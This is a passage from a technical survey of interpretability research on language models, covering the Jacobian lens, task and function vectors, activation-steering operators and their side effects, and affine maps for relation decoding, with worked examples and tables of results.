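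In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the approximation error was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. They attribute the lens's failure in early layers to this error. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

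The argument has another gap even if the states are Gaussian, because the last hidden state depends on other positions as well as on h. Suppose the output copies the state at another position, and that state always equals h in ordinary text. Regressing the output on h then gives a slope of 1, but the Jacobian with respect to h is 0 because changing h alone has no effect on the output.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the explanation is useful but incomplete. They built a "template lens", justified by Stein's lemma, to cover words of several tokens. For each word, they averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear, subtracted the overall average, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance matrix, with a small term added for stability. This lens worked about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes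 showed the answer too early instead of the intermediate step. One would expect this if regression picks up correlations that derivatives exclude.

Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. A small share of pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs connect a position with itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many other positions. The researchers rebuilt the lens from different sets of pairs and counted how many combinations of layer and position showed the intermediate concept among the top ten tokens.

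| Pairs in the average | Average count over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |

Dropping the weaker pairs helped on average, but not on two-step questions. Same-position effects alone preserved most of the lens's performance. Averaging over later positions therefore added fairly little in this model, even though it is central to the idea of what a model might say in the future.

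### The coherence explanation

Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive the average, and their answer does not require Gaussian states. Take a direction v of length 1, and let Kv be the effect, to first order, that a change along v has on the last hidden state a certain number of tokens later. They define three quantities:

- **Magnitude** is the average length of Kv over all contexts and distances.
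- **Lag coherence** measures whether the effect stays the same from token to token. First average Kv over distances within each context, then divide the average length of the results by the magnitude.
- **Context coherence** measures whether contexts agree. It is the length of the average of Kv over everything, divided by the average length of the per-context results.

The second and third quantities lie between 0 and 1. In the product of all three, the denominators cancel, so

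‖Jv‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Suppose a change along v shifts the output at every later token by 2 in three of four contexts and by −2 in the fourth. The magnitude is 2 and the lag coherence is 1. The average effect across contexts is 1, so the context coherence is 0.5 and the product of the three quantities is 1. In the earlier example with rows (0, 2) and (0, −2), the context coherence of the second coordinate is 0.

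None of the three quantities depends on how much the hidden states vary along v. The J-space can therefore have large effects while accounting for little of the variance, as Gurnee and colleagues found.

The equation is true by definition, but experiments can show whether the lens's directions keep these properties on new text. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the lens's strongest singular directions had higher values of all three quantities on held-out text than random directions. The directions of greatest variance also had surprisingly large magnitudes. In Qwen3-14B, these high-variance directions matched the lens's directions after the fifth. The tests used one layer per model and one dataset.

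Ostrow and colleagues made stronger predictions for small two-layer transformers. They trained the transformers on sequences that depend on three hidden variables, each of which moves around a ring of possible values. In one experiment, the variables differed only in their probability (0.8, 0.9 or 0.95) of continuing their course at each step instead of jumping to a random value. As the theory predicts, the lens ranked the most persistent variable first in every run. In a second experiment, the variables moved at different speeds, so that their effects increasingly cancelled from token to token. The lens again ranked them in the predicted order, except at one layer in one run. A third experiment, which varied context coherence, also gave the predicted order, but the results were noisier.

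Weighting the effects before averaging can prevent them from cancelling over tokens. An effect of 2, −2, 2 and −2 at successive tokens averages to zero, but multiplying every second value by −1 first gives an average of 2. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this to a family of lenses that multiply the effect τ tokens later by e^(−iωτ), where ω is the rate of rotation the lens is meant to detect. In the small transformers, lenses with different values of ω revealed variables that moved at different speeds. Such lenses might help find grammatical information, which changes from word to word, but this is untested in large language models.

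The two explanations are compatible, because one concerns how close the average is to a regression and the other concerns which effects remain in the average. The coherence account rests on weaker assumptions, and its predictions hold in small models. But it mainly describes singular directions, while researchers read the lens through token directions, which are mixtures of singular directions.

### Directions that ordinary text never takes

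Hidden states from real text probably fill only a small region of the residual stream. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, November 2026) treats this region as a curved surface. A small change to a state can move it along the surface, towards other states that text can produce, or off the surface. Each Jacobian is then the sum of an on-surface part and an off-surface part, and so is the average Jacobian.

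Mackey and colleagues found that a lens built only from the on-surface part recovered intermediate concepts substantially worse than the full lens in Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B. Much of the useful signal came from the off-surface part, although they had expected most of it to come from the on-surface part. From the middle layers onwards, the on-surface parts cancelled more strongly in the average.

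This is a problem for using the lens to describe what the model does with text. A model's behaviour on real hidden states does not determine the off-surface part of its Jacobian, just as the functions x³ and x have the same values at x = 1 and x = −1 but derivatives of 3 and 1 there. In principle, the readouts could therefore change without any change in what the model writes. Mackey and colleagues suspect that the off-surface part is still informative, because training tends to produce simple functions, which behave similarly on and off the surface.

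The split depends on how well they located the surface. They estimated its directions by tracing small changes between similar input tokens through the network, and kept only the strongest directions. Any real direction this procedure missed would count as off-surface and make the on-surface lens look worse than it is. The procedure did recover the correct directions in a tiny network whose structure they knew.

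The readable content of the hidden state itself seems to lie mostly along the surface. When Mackey and colleagues kept the ordinary lens but removed the off-surface part of each hidden state, Qwen's readouts improved on five of six tasks and stayed about the same on the sixth. Results for the other two models were mixed, especially on arithmetic.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers reuse the same layers. Wang and Reid computed lenses for two of them, Ouro and Huginn-0125, treating each pass through a layer as a separate layer. Huginn-0125 applies a core of four layers 16 times.

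In Ouro, a lens that targets the final output shows mostly punctuation during the first three loops, but lenses that target the end of each loop show meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards. The concept "Italy" from the boot riddle is present in the middle of both the second and third loops, but the averaged Jacobian between them does not map it from one to the other. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into a form close to output tokens, and that the next loop converts them back with a nonlinear computation that no single matrix captures.

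Huginn has no such requirement. Its concepts persist through all 16 repetitions, but a lens for Huginn works only over a distance of about two repetitions. Because the layers repeat, lenses at the same distance from their targets are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. A long-range lens can therefore fail to read content that is still present, so a blank readout from a distant layer is weak evidence that the layer contains nothing.

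### Mamba models and the limits of replication

Mamba models carry information from token to token in a recurrent state, in addition to the residual stream. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, computed a second lens from the derivative of the output with respect to this recurrent state. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, this lens recovered intermediate concepts better than the residual stream lens on all six kinds of prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recurrent state lens scored 0.795 on arithmetic and 0.706 on spelling mistakes, while the residual stream lens scored 0.460 and 0.303.

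The two lenses can give different readings at the same token. For the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern ...", one layer's recurrent state has "Seattle" as its top token from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returns to the top at the end. Someone using only a residual stream lens could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the information about the city.

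Swaps were much less successful. The table compares these models with three others: Pythia, an ordinary transformer; Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention; and Qwen3.6-27B, from the study of looped transformers. The Qwen swaps used a somewhat different formula, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | Two-step questions correct before the swap | Two-step answers changed as predicted | Same swap, different questions |
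|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 47 of 90 | 80 of 192 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 19 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 13 of 192 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 20 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 30 of 192 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 25 of 90 | 7 of 90 | 12 of 192 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 27 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 23 of 192 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 49 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 29 of 192 |

The Qwen results are fairly close to those for Claude, which is good evidence that the causal effects are not peculiar to Anthropic's models. One exception is that Sonnet 4.5 usually named a concept researchers had injected into its hidden states, but Qwen did so in none of 101 trials. The small models often couldn't answer the questions in the first place, so their low figures are weak evidence about the lens or about Mamba.

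Part of the difficulty is the swap itself. If the new concept already has a larger coordinate than the old one, exchanging them makes the new concept weaker. Wang and Reid tried an edit that always pushes the state from the old direction a towards the new direction b:

h′ = h + |h · a| (b − a)

where a and b have length 1. When the task was simply to name the new concept, success in Mamba-2 rose from 114 to 333 out of 335 trials. On two-step questions, the models often just said the new concept. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, for example, the right answer to a question about the scientist's first name would be "Isaac", and saying "Newton" does not count. A direction that makes a model say a word is therefore not necessarily one that the model can use to reason about what the word refers to.

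## Tasks and concepts as added vectors

The concept swaps in the Jacobian lens experiments need a separate calculation for every hidden state. A simpler operator adds the same vector v to every state, so that h becomes h + v. The idea is older than the transformer. Word2Vec, a 2013 model, gives each word one fixed vector, and Paris − France + Poland lands near its vector for Warsaw. The offset Paris − France thus acts as a rule that takes countries to their capitals. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this arithmetic to the way transformers pick up a task from examples.

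### Vectors that stand in for examples

Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a language model usually continues with "light", although the prompt never states the rule. Researchers call this in-context learning. In October 2023, two groups showed that a single vector can do much of the work of the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build a function vector in four steps:

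1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, and record each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Intervene on the heads to find the few that strongly affect whether the model performs the task.
3. Average each of these heads' outputs over the prompts and add up the averages.
4. Add the result to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt without examples.

The vectors worked best in middle layers, and they also worked in ordinary text unlike the original prompts. They often contained information about which words are possible answers, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector. Some vectors could be combined. For example, given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model can copy the first or last country, or name its capital. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "capital of the last country" by adding the vectors for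 "capital of the first" and "copy the last" and subtracting the vector for "copy the first".

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) uses a whole hidden state instead. It takes the state at the final arrow of a prompt with examples and puts it in place of the state at the arrow in a new prompt, such as "dark →". The table gives some accuracies for Pythia 12B.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples |
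|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Present to past tense | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Person to language | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Next letter | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Previous letter | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if using it works about as well as prompting the model with examples and better than prompting it without any. The vectors for the past-tense and previous-letter tasks do not meet this standard.

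A task vector replaces a state instead of being added to it. The replacement is the same for every query, so the query word can affect the answer only through its own position, which later layers read by attention. The task vector therefore cannot be an offset between a word and its answer, and a function vector need not be one either. Bau (2023), a co-author of the function vector paper, stresses that function vectors, unlike word vectors, trigger complex calculations instead of just making linear steps.

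### Why one vector cannot swap two states

An offset cannot swap two different vectors A and B. It would have to equal both B − A and A − B, which is possible only if A and B are the same. For example, adding (−2, 1) takes (3, 1) to (1, 2), but it takes (1, 2) to (−1, 3) instead of back to (3, 1). So no single added vector can turn lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower-case letters, if the sum itself has to be the answer.

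But the later layers act nonlinearly on the sum. Suppose the first number x in a state is 1 for a lower-case letter and −1 for a capital, and the second number t is an instruction that is normally 0. Suppose also that a later layer has two ReLU neurons, max(0, x + 2t − 2) and max(0, −x + 2t − 2), and that it subtracts twice the first neuron's output from x and adds twice the second's. When t = 0, both neurons output 0 and x stays the same. Adding the vector (0, 1) sets t to 1, and the layer then turns 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. An added vector can therefore trigger a swap that addition alone cannot perform, but whether the vectors added in real models do this is an empirical question.

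### Where task vectors fail

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. They start from transformers with linear attention, which has no softmax. Up to a constant, one such layer can predict the answer to a query x as

Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where x_i and y_i are the input and output of the i-th example. If one combined example (x*, y*) replaces them all, the prediction is y*(x* · x). The matrix that takes x to this prediction has rank one, so every prediction is a multiple of y*. If such a matrix takes x to y and y to x, both vectors lie on one line. Then y = cx and x = cy for some number c, so c² = 1 and y is either x or −x.

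They tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing both directions of a task in one prompt, as in "a → A, B → b". Each cell gives the accuracy with ten examples, then with the task vector.

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to capitals | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 |
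| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |

The result is clearest for letters, where the model with the task vector still produced the right letter but chose its case almost at random. On the other mixed tasks, the model had trouble even with the examples. Task vectors did well at copying letters (0.98) and fairly well at antonyms (0.73, compared with 0.83 for examples). Dong and colleagues interpret these two tasks as the two exceptions, y = x and y = −x.

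However, the rank-one account predicts failures that do not occur. A rank-one matrix cannot map 26 lowercase letters to 26 different capitals, or copy 26 different letters, because all its outputs lie on one line. Task vectors do both almost perfectly, so real models must be using something that the linear theory leaves out. A simpler possible explanation for the antonym result is that the model already has a computation for "give the opposite", which is the same instruction in both directions, and one vector can trigger it.

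Dong and colleagues also put a separate task vector at every arrow of prompts that still contained examples. On two-way tasks with four examples, Llama-13B's accuracy was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow, and 72.5% with one at every arrow. The gain was modest, and adding examples helped much more than adding vectors.

### How the examples add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested more directly whether function vectors are sums over examples. They computed the function vector v of a single prompt. Then they blocked attention so that the last position could see only the query and the i-th example, which gave a separate vector v_i for each example. Finally, they fitted

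v ≈ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real function vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. Adding the sum to prompts without examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

The architecture partly explains this, because each head's output is already a weighted average over positions, and a function vector is a sum of such outputs. The experiment also shows that one weight per example, shared by all heads and all prompts in a batch, is nearly enough.

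The weights depend on context. "Put → put" could be an example of copying or of the past tense, while "go → went" fits only the past tense. In prompts with ten such examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the heads' attention to examples when examples could not exchange information, and 61% when they could. Wang and colleagues then combined the attention scores from one kind of run with the content that attention moves from the other. Better attention scores improved the function vector more, and more consistently, than better content did. Examples thus seem to influence one another mainly by changing how much weight each one gets.

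This is hard to reconcile with the linear formula above, where an example's weight depends on its similarity to the query. In capitalisation tasks, however, changing the query disturbed the heads' preference for unambiguous examples more than changing the examples did. This may help explain the failure on mixed letter cases, since a task vector comes from a prompt with a different query and cannot adapt to the new one.

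### Facts and negation

For some facts, the vector may really be an offset. Bu and colleagues model each task as a direction a, and the distinction between its possible answers as a perpendicular direction b. A question word has the vector 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, and its answer has a + b or a − b. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), "Japan" could be (0.1, 1) and "Tokyo" (1, 1). Adding a to "Japan" gives (1.1, 1), which is close to "Tokyo". Adding a again gives (2.1, 1), which still points more towards "Tokyo" than "Japan", so adding a doesn't turn a capital back into its country.

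Bu and colleagues prove that training on question-and-answer sentences leads a one-layer transformer to extract the vector a from the prompt and add it to the query. When trained on bare word pairs instead, the transformer memorises details of individual words. The proof covers softmax attention and normalisation, which makes it more realistic than the linear theory. But it assumes that answers differ from question words by a common offset, so it explains how training could find such an offset but not why language would contain one. As evidence for the assumption, they plot hidden states of GPT-2 Medium for two tasks, including naming capitals. They limit their claim to some factual tasks with one-token answers.

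Negation is a harder test because the answer depends on the structure of a sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B to find the negating word in a sentence, or the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", these are "not" and "call customer service often". They tested each model only on sentences it had answered correctly when given ten examples. Function and task vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen at finding the negating word, but only 0% to 50% at finding what it negates.

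The first result may be less impressive than it looks, because the sentences contained only "not", "no" or "n't", and a vector that just made "not" more likely could often give the right answer. The second result could reflect the difficulty of producing several words with one vector, but accuracy was also low when the model had to give only the last word of the negated part. Task vectors did better than function vectors here, especially in later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this is because task vectors replace a state and can therefore overwrite earlier results, while function vectors are only added to it.

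### Four steering operators

Researchers also add vectors to change the topic, style or truthfulness of a model's output, a method they call activation steering. The vector is usually a difference of means, which is the average state for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. The table compares addition with three alternatives. In the table, d and e are perpendicular vectors of length 1, p is the part of h in the plane they span, and α sets the strength.

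| Operator | Formula | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv | Differences between states, and everything perpendicular to v |
| Projection | h − (d · h)d | Everything perpendicular to d |
| Rotation in a plane | h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · d + sin θ · e) | The length of h, and everything outside the plane |
| Affine transport | ωa + β for each coordinate a | The order of the values in each coordinate |

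Suppose d is (1, 0), e is (0, 1), and the state h is (3, 1). Adding 2d gives (5, 1), projection gives (0, 1), and rotation to 90 degrees gives about (0, 3.16). Projection can only remove a feature. Amplification does the opposite, lengthening the part of h along d, but *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that it cannot introduce a feature that is absent.

The rotation formula comes from *Angular Steering* (2025). It moves every state to the same angle instead of turning each by the same amount, so (3, 1) and (1, 3), which an ordinary rotation would keep distinct, both end at (0, 3.16). *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes the method's poor results on honesty to the loss of this distinction. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the angle and the behaviour was only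 −0.29. *Angular Steering* acknowledges that it chooses the plane by rules of thumb.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) suggests that preserving a state's length during steering is not always best. In seven models, a state's direction carried most of the information about a concept, but under strong steering, a modest increase in length could leave more room for other features and keep the model usable.

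Affine transport tries to match the spread of the target states as well as their average. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, take one coordinate at a time and sort its values a_i in the source texts and b_i in the target texts. They then fit a line through the pairs of equal rank:

ω = Σ(a_i − m_a)(b_i − m_b) / Σ(a_i − m_a)², β = m_b − ωm_a

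where m_a and m_b are the two averages. If the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 10, 14 and 18, then ω is 4 and β is 6, and the line matches all three. Adding the difference of means gives 13, 14 and 15, which have the right average but too little spread. A strength λ between 0 and 1 mixes the old value with the new one, as (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β).

Addition is the special case ω = 1. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) points out that addition is the optimal transport map between two Gaussian distributions with equal covariances. Affine transport can handle unequal spreads, but it ignores correlations between coordinates. Unlike the other three operators, it also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is a drawback when the axes have no special meaning. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the method acts after normalisation in Gemma and after feed-forward matrices in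 Llama.

Matching the spread as well as the mean improved truthfulness only slightly more than shifting the mean alone. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B scored 21.1% without steering, 25.1% after a mean shift and 26.0% after affine transport. Llama 3 8B scored 25.5%, 32.9% and 33.2%. Both operators slightly lowered accuracy on general exam questions. The clearer benefit of affine transport was that its best steering strength was easier to predict. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma towards seven topics, affine transport worked best near λ = 1, where the median rate of on-topic sentences was 87%, while the mean shift worked best near λ = 2.5.

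### Side effects

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the average of (f · (h′ − h))² over all other feature directions f, where h and h′ are the states before and after steering. For example, adding (2, 0) to the state changes the measured strength of a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) by 1.2. If features cluster in some directions, steps of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

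Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards behaviours such as thoroughness and measured the side effects. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. A single contrast, between terse answers and longer, more elaborate ones, explained about 64% of the variance in these effects.

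Side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 19% of the variance.

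Steering toward behaviour A can affect B differently than steering toward B affects A, even if the model's processing is linear. The vector v that produces a behaviour can differ from the vector r that best detects it, so the effect of A on B is r_B · v_A, while the effect of B on A is r_A · v_B. Ong and colleagues use this to predict side effects. Using only ordinary text, they fit a linear map W from the steered layer to a layer four or five layers later, and predict the effect of A on B as r_B · Wv_A. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the largest predicted effects, the sign was correct 68% to 78% of the time.

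These forecasts are useful but far from the 0.79 to 0.91 obtained from repeated measurements. Using the real change in the hidden state instead of Wv_A improved them little, so most of the error seems to come from the detectors rather than the linear map.

Some side effects come from changes in attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removed the part of a steering vector that most redirects attention away from important tokens. The remaining vector kept nearly all its length and over 95% of its intended effect. An effective vector may still work by disturbing the model generally, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with controls of the same length, controls from shuffled labels, and controls that change unrelated outputs by the same amount.

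### Directions that steer the opposite way

Adding a direction that detects a concept well can still suppress that concept. Suppose a model's state is (x, y) and its tendency to express a concept is 3x − y. Ordinary texts produce the state (1, 1) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. The y coordinate then detects the concept perfectly, but increasing it makes the model express the concept less.

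Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in the attention heads of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one head of Qwen 2.5 14B, the difference of means separated wealth-seeking answers from others with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet adding it steadily reduced the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers. They looked for the three clearest cases for each model and concept, so these don't show how common the problem is.

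Torop and colleagues also found a way to identify inverted directions without generating text. They add the direction to a head's output and check whether later heads that detect the concept respond as if the concept were present or absent. This test classified 82% of 90 selected directions correctly. They then used the test to reverse signs in a standard method that steers the heads that best detect a concept, which improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. One exception was truthfulness in Qwen, where the standard method raised the score from 0.83 to 0.91 and the version with reversed signs raised it only to 0.86.

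## Relations as affine maps

An affine map Ws + b, where s is a subject's hidden state, W is a matrix and b is a vector, can move different subjects in different directions, which adding a fixed vector cannot do. Researchers have looked for one such map per relation. For example, the map for "plays the instrument" should take the subject Miles Davis to the object "trumpet".

### Relations as matrices

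*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Training adjusts the vectors and matrices so that multiplying a concept's vector by a relation's matrix gives a vector close to that of the related concept.

Their simplest example uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "+3", with 9 wrapping around to 0. One solution places the digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and makes each operation a rotation. The digit 4 is then at 144 degrees, and "+3" rotates it by 108 degrees to 252, the position of 7. After training on 70 of the 90 possible sums, the method found an equivalent arrangement and completed all 90 correctly.

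Training cannot simply minimise the distance between Ra and b, where R is the relation's matrix and a and b are the two concepts, because setting everything to zero would achieve that. Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximise

exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

where the sum runs over all concepts v. The right answer therefore has to be closer to Ra than the wrong ones are. On relations within families, such as "aunt", the method generalised better than any previously published one, according to Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*.

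These relations are linear by design. Language models have no such matrices built in, so whether one describes how a model recalls a fact is an empirical question.

### Estimating the map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derived the maps from the model itself. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at the last token of the name in some middle layer. Let o be the last hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, o is a function F(s). Near the state s_i of a particular subject, the Jacobian J_i gives the approximation

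F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i(s − s_i)

They compute this for eight subjects of the same relation and average the results:

W = average of J_i, b = average of F(s_i) − J_i s_i

Each prompt starts with the other seven examples, which makes the model more likely to answer in the intended form.

This W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues measured the change along straight lines between pairs of subjects and found that it averaged 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted change in the four relations they list. The S-shaped function tanh shows how this can happen. Its slope is 0.42 at both −1 and 1 but averages 0.76 between them, so a slope estimated at either point has to be multiplied by 1.8 to predict the full change.

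Hernandez and colleagues use βWs + b, with one constant β for each model. For GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, they set β to 2.25. On average, the map gave the model's own answer for 43% of subjects with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25. They attribute the need for β to normalisation, which keeps the output from changing in proportion to a state's length.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, write the map in a form that makes the role of β clearer:

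prediction = average of F(s_i) + β × average of J_i(s − s_i)

The first term is the same for every subject, and the second depends on how the subject differs from the reference subjects. If β is too small, the first term dominates and the map gives nearly every subject the same answer. This version recomputes b for each β. Hernandez and colleagues keep b fixed, so in their version β also shifts every prediction by the same additional vector.

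### Faithfulness and editing

Hernandez and colleagues measure faithfulness by how often the map's top token matches the model's. They test only subjects for which the model answers correctly, so a prediction that matches the model's is also factually correct.

Their causal test runs the map backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they take the output state o′ from a prompt about a guitarist and compute

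Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They then add Δs to the state s and run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top token. Since b cancels in the difference o′ − o, the edit tests only the matrix.

The exact inverse does not work well in practice. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.01, and the desired change in the output is (2, 1). The exact inverse gives a change of (1, 100) in the subject's state. That change takes the state far from anything the model normally processes, where the approximation no longer holds. The rank-one inverse keeps only the stronger direction and gives (1, 0), which changes the output by (2, 0). The second output coordinate stays unchanged, but the state remains close to normal. Hernandez and colleagues use inverses with ranks between 17 and 243, in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. The edits improved as the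 rank increased to about 256, then got worse.

The edits succeeded in 81% of cases on average, and the success rate exceeded faithfulness in almost every relation. In a comparison across layers, the edits worked about as well as replacing the subject's state with the guitarist's. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions W picks out, but weaker evidence about the map as a whole. The steps are 2.25 times as long as the scaled map implies, because shorter ones were less effective. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and rank that gave the best edits. They report a correlation of 0.84 across relations between faithfulness and edit success, but they chose β to make the two agree. With β = 1, the correlation is 0.58.

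They do not report whether an edit also changes other facts about the subject. Changing Miles Davis's instrument might also change his birthplace, since the edited state approximates the state for another person.

### Which relations pass

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including general knowledge, word forms and stereotypes such as the gender of occupations. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, which are all now old. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test for 28 of the relations on OLMo-3-7B, a model from 2025. The second column gives the number of different answers in the original dataset.

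| Relation | Answers | GPT-J: faithfulness | GPT-J: edits | OLMo-3-7B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 | not tested |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
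| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The main result is that the maps were faithful for most subjects in 48% of the relations. "Most" seems to mean more than 60% here, since 22 of the 46 relations listed in the detailed results for GPT-J are above 60%, while 31 are above 50%.

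The newer model's scores are often higher, but the two columns are not strictly comparable because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they scored, which inflates their figures. The worst failures are still the same in both models. GPT-J gave the correct CEO for 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of these answers at any layer.

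Hernandez and colleagues found their maps more faithful than four simpler rules: decoding the subject's state directly, adding the average difference between output and subject, fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples, and applying their own method to the subject's initial vector. The regression is a weak baseline because eight examples barely constrain such a large matrix, while each Jacobian describes the response to changes in every direction. The comparison shows that Jacobians need fewer examples, but it doesn't show that regression would fail with enough of them.

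Scoring only the first token inflates some results. When OLMo-3-7B had to name people's universities, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 subjects. A map that always produced that token would be faithful in most cases without containing any fact about the person.

Faithfulness also depends on the layer. For "plays the sport of", the map was faithful from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, after which faithfulness fell sharply. When Hernandez and colleagues removed those words, so that the sport directly followed the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They suggest that later layers erase facts about the current word to predict the next one.

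Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, consider the Jacobian estimate crude and train a linear map instead. The map takes the model's state for a text such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie" and predicts the probabilities that the model would give to "past", "present" and "future" if asked about the tense. On this task, the predictions diverged from the model's probabilities by an average of about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B. Linearity also varied with the layer and the wording of the question. Hernandez and colleagues had found that wording made little difference in GPT-J, where four versions of the question about capitals gave a faithfulness of 0.84 to 0.87.

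The map is trained to predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, but a linear map from its middle layers could still approximately predict its wrong answers.

### The attribute lens

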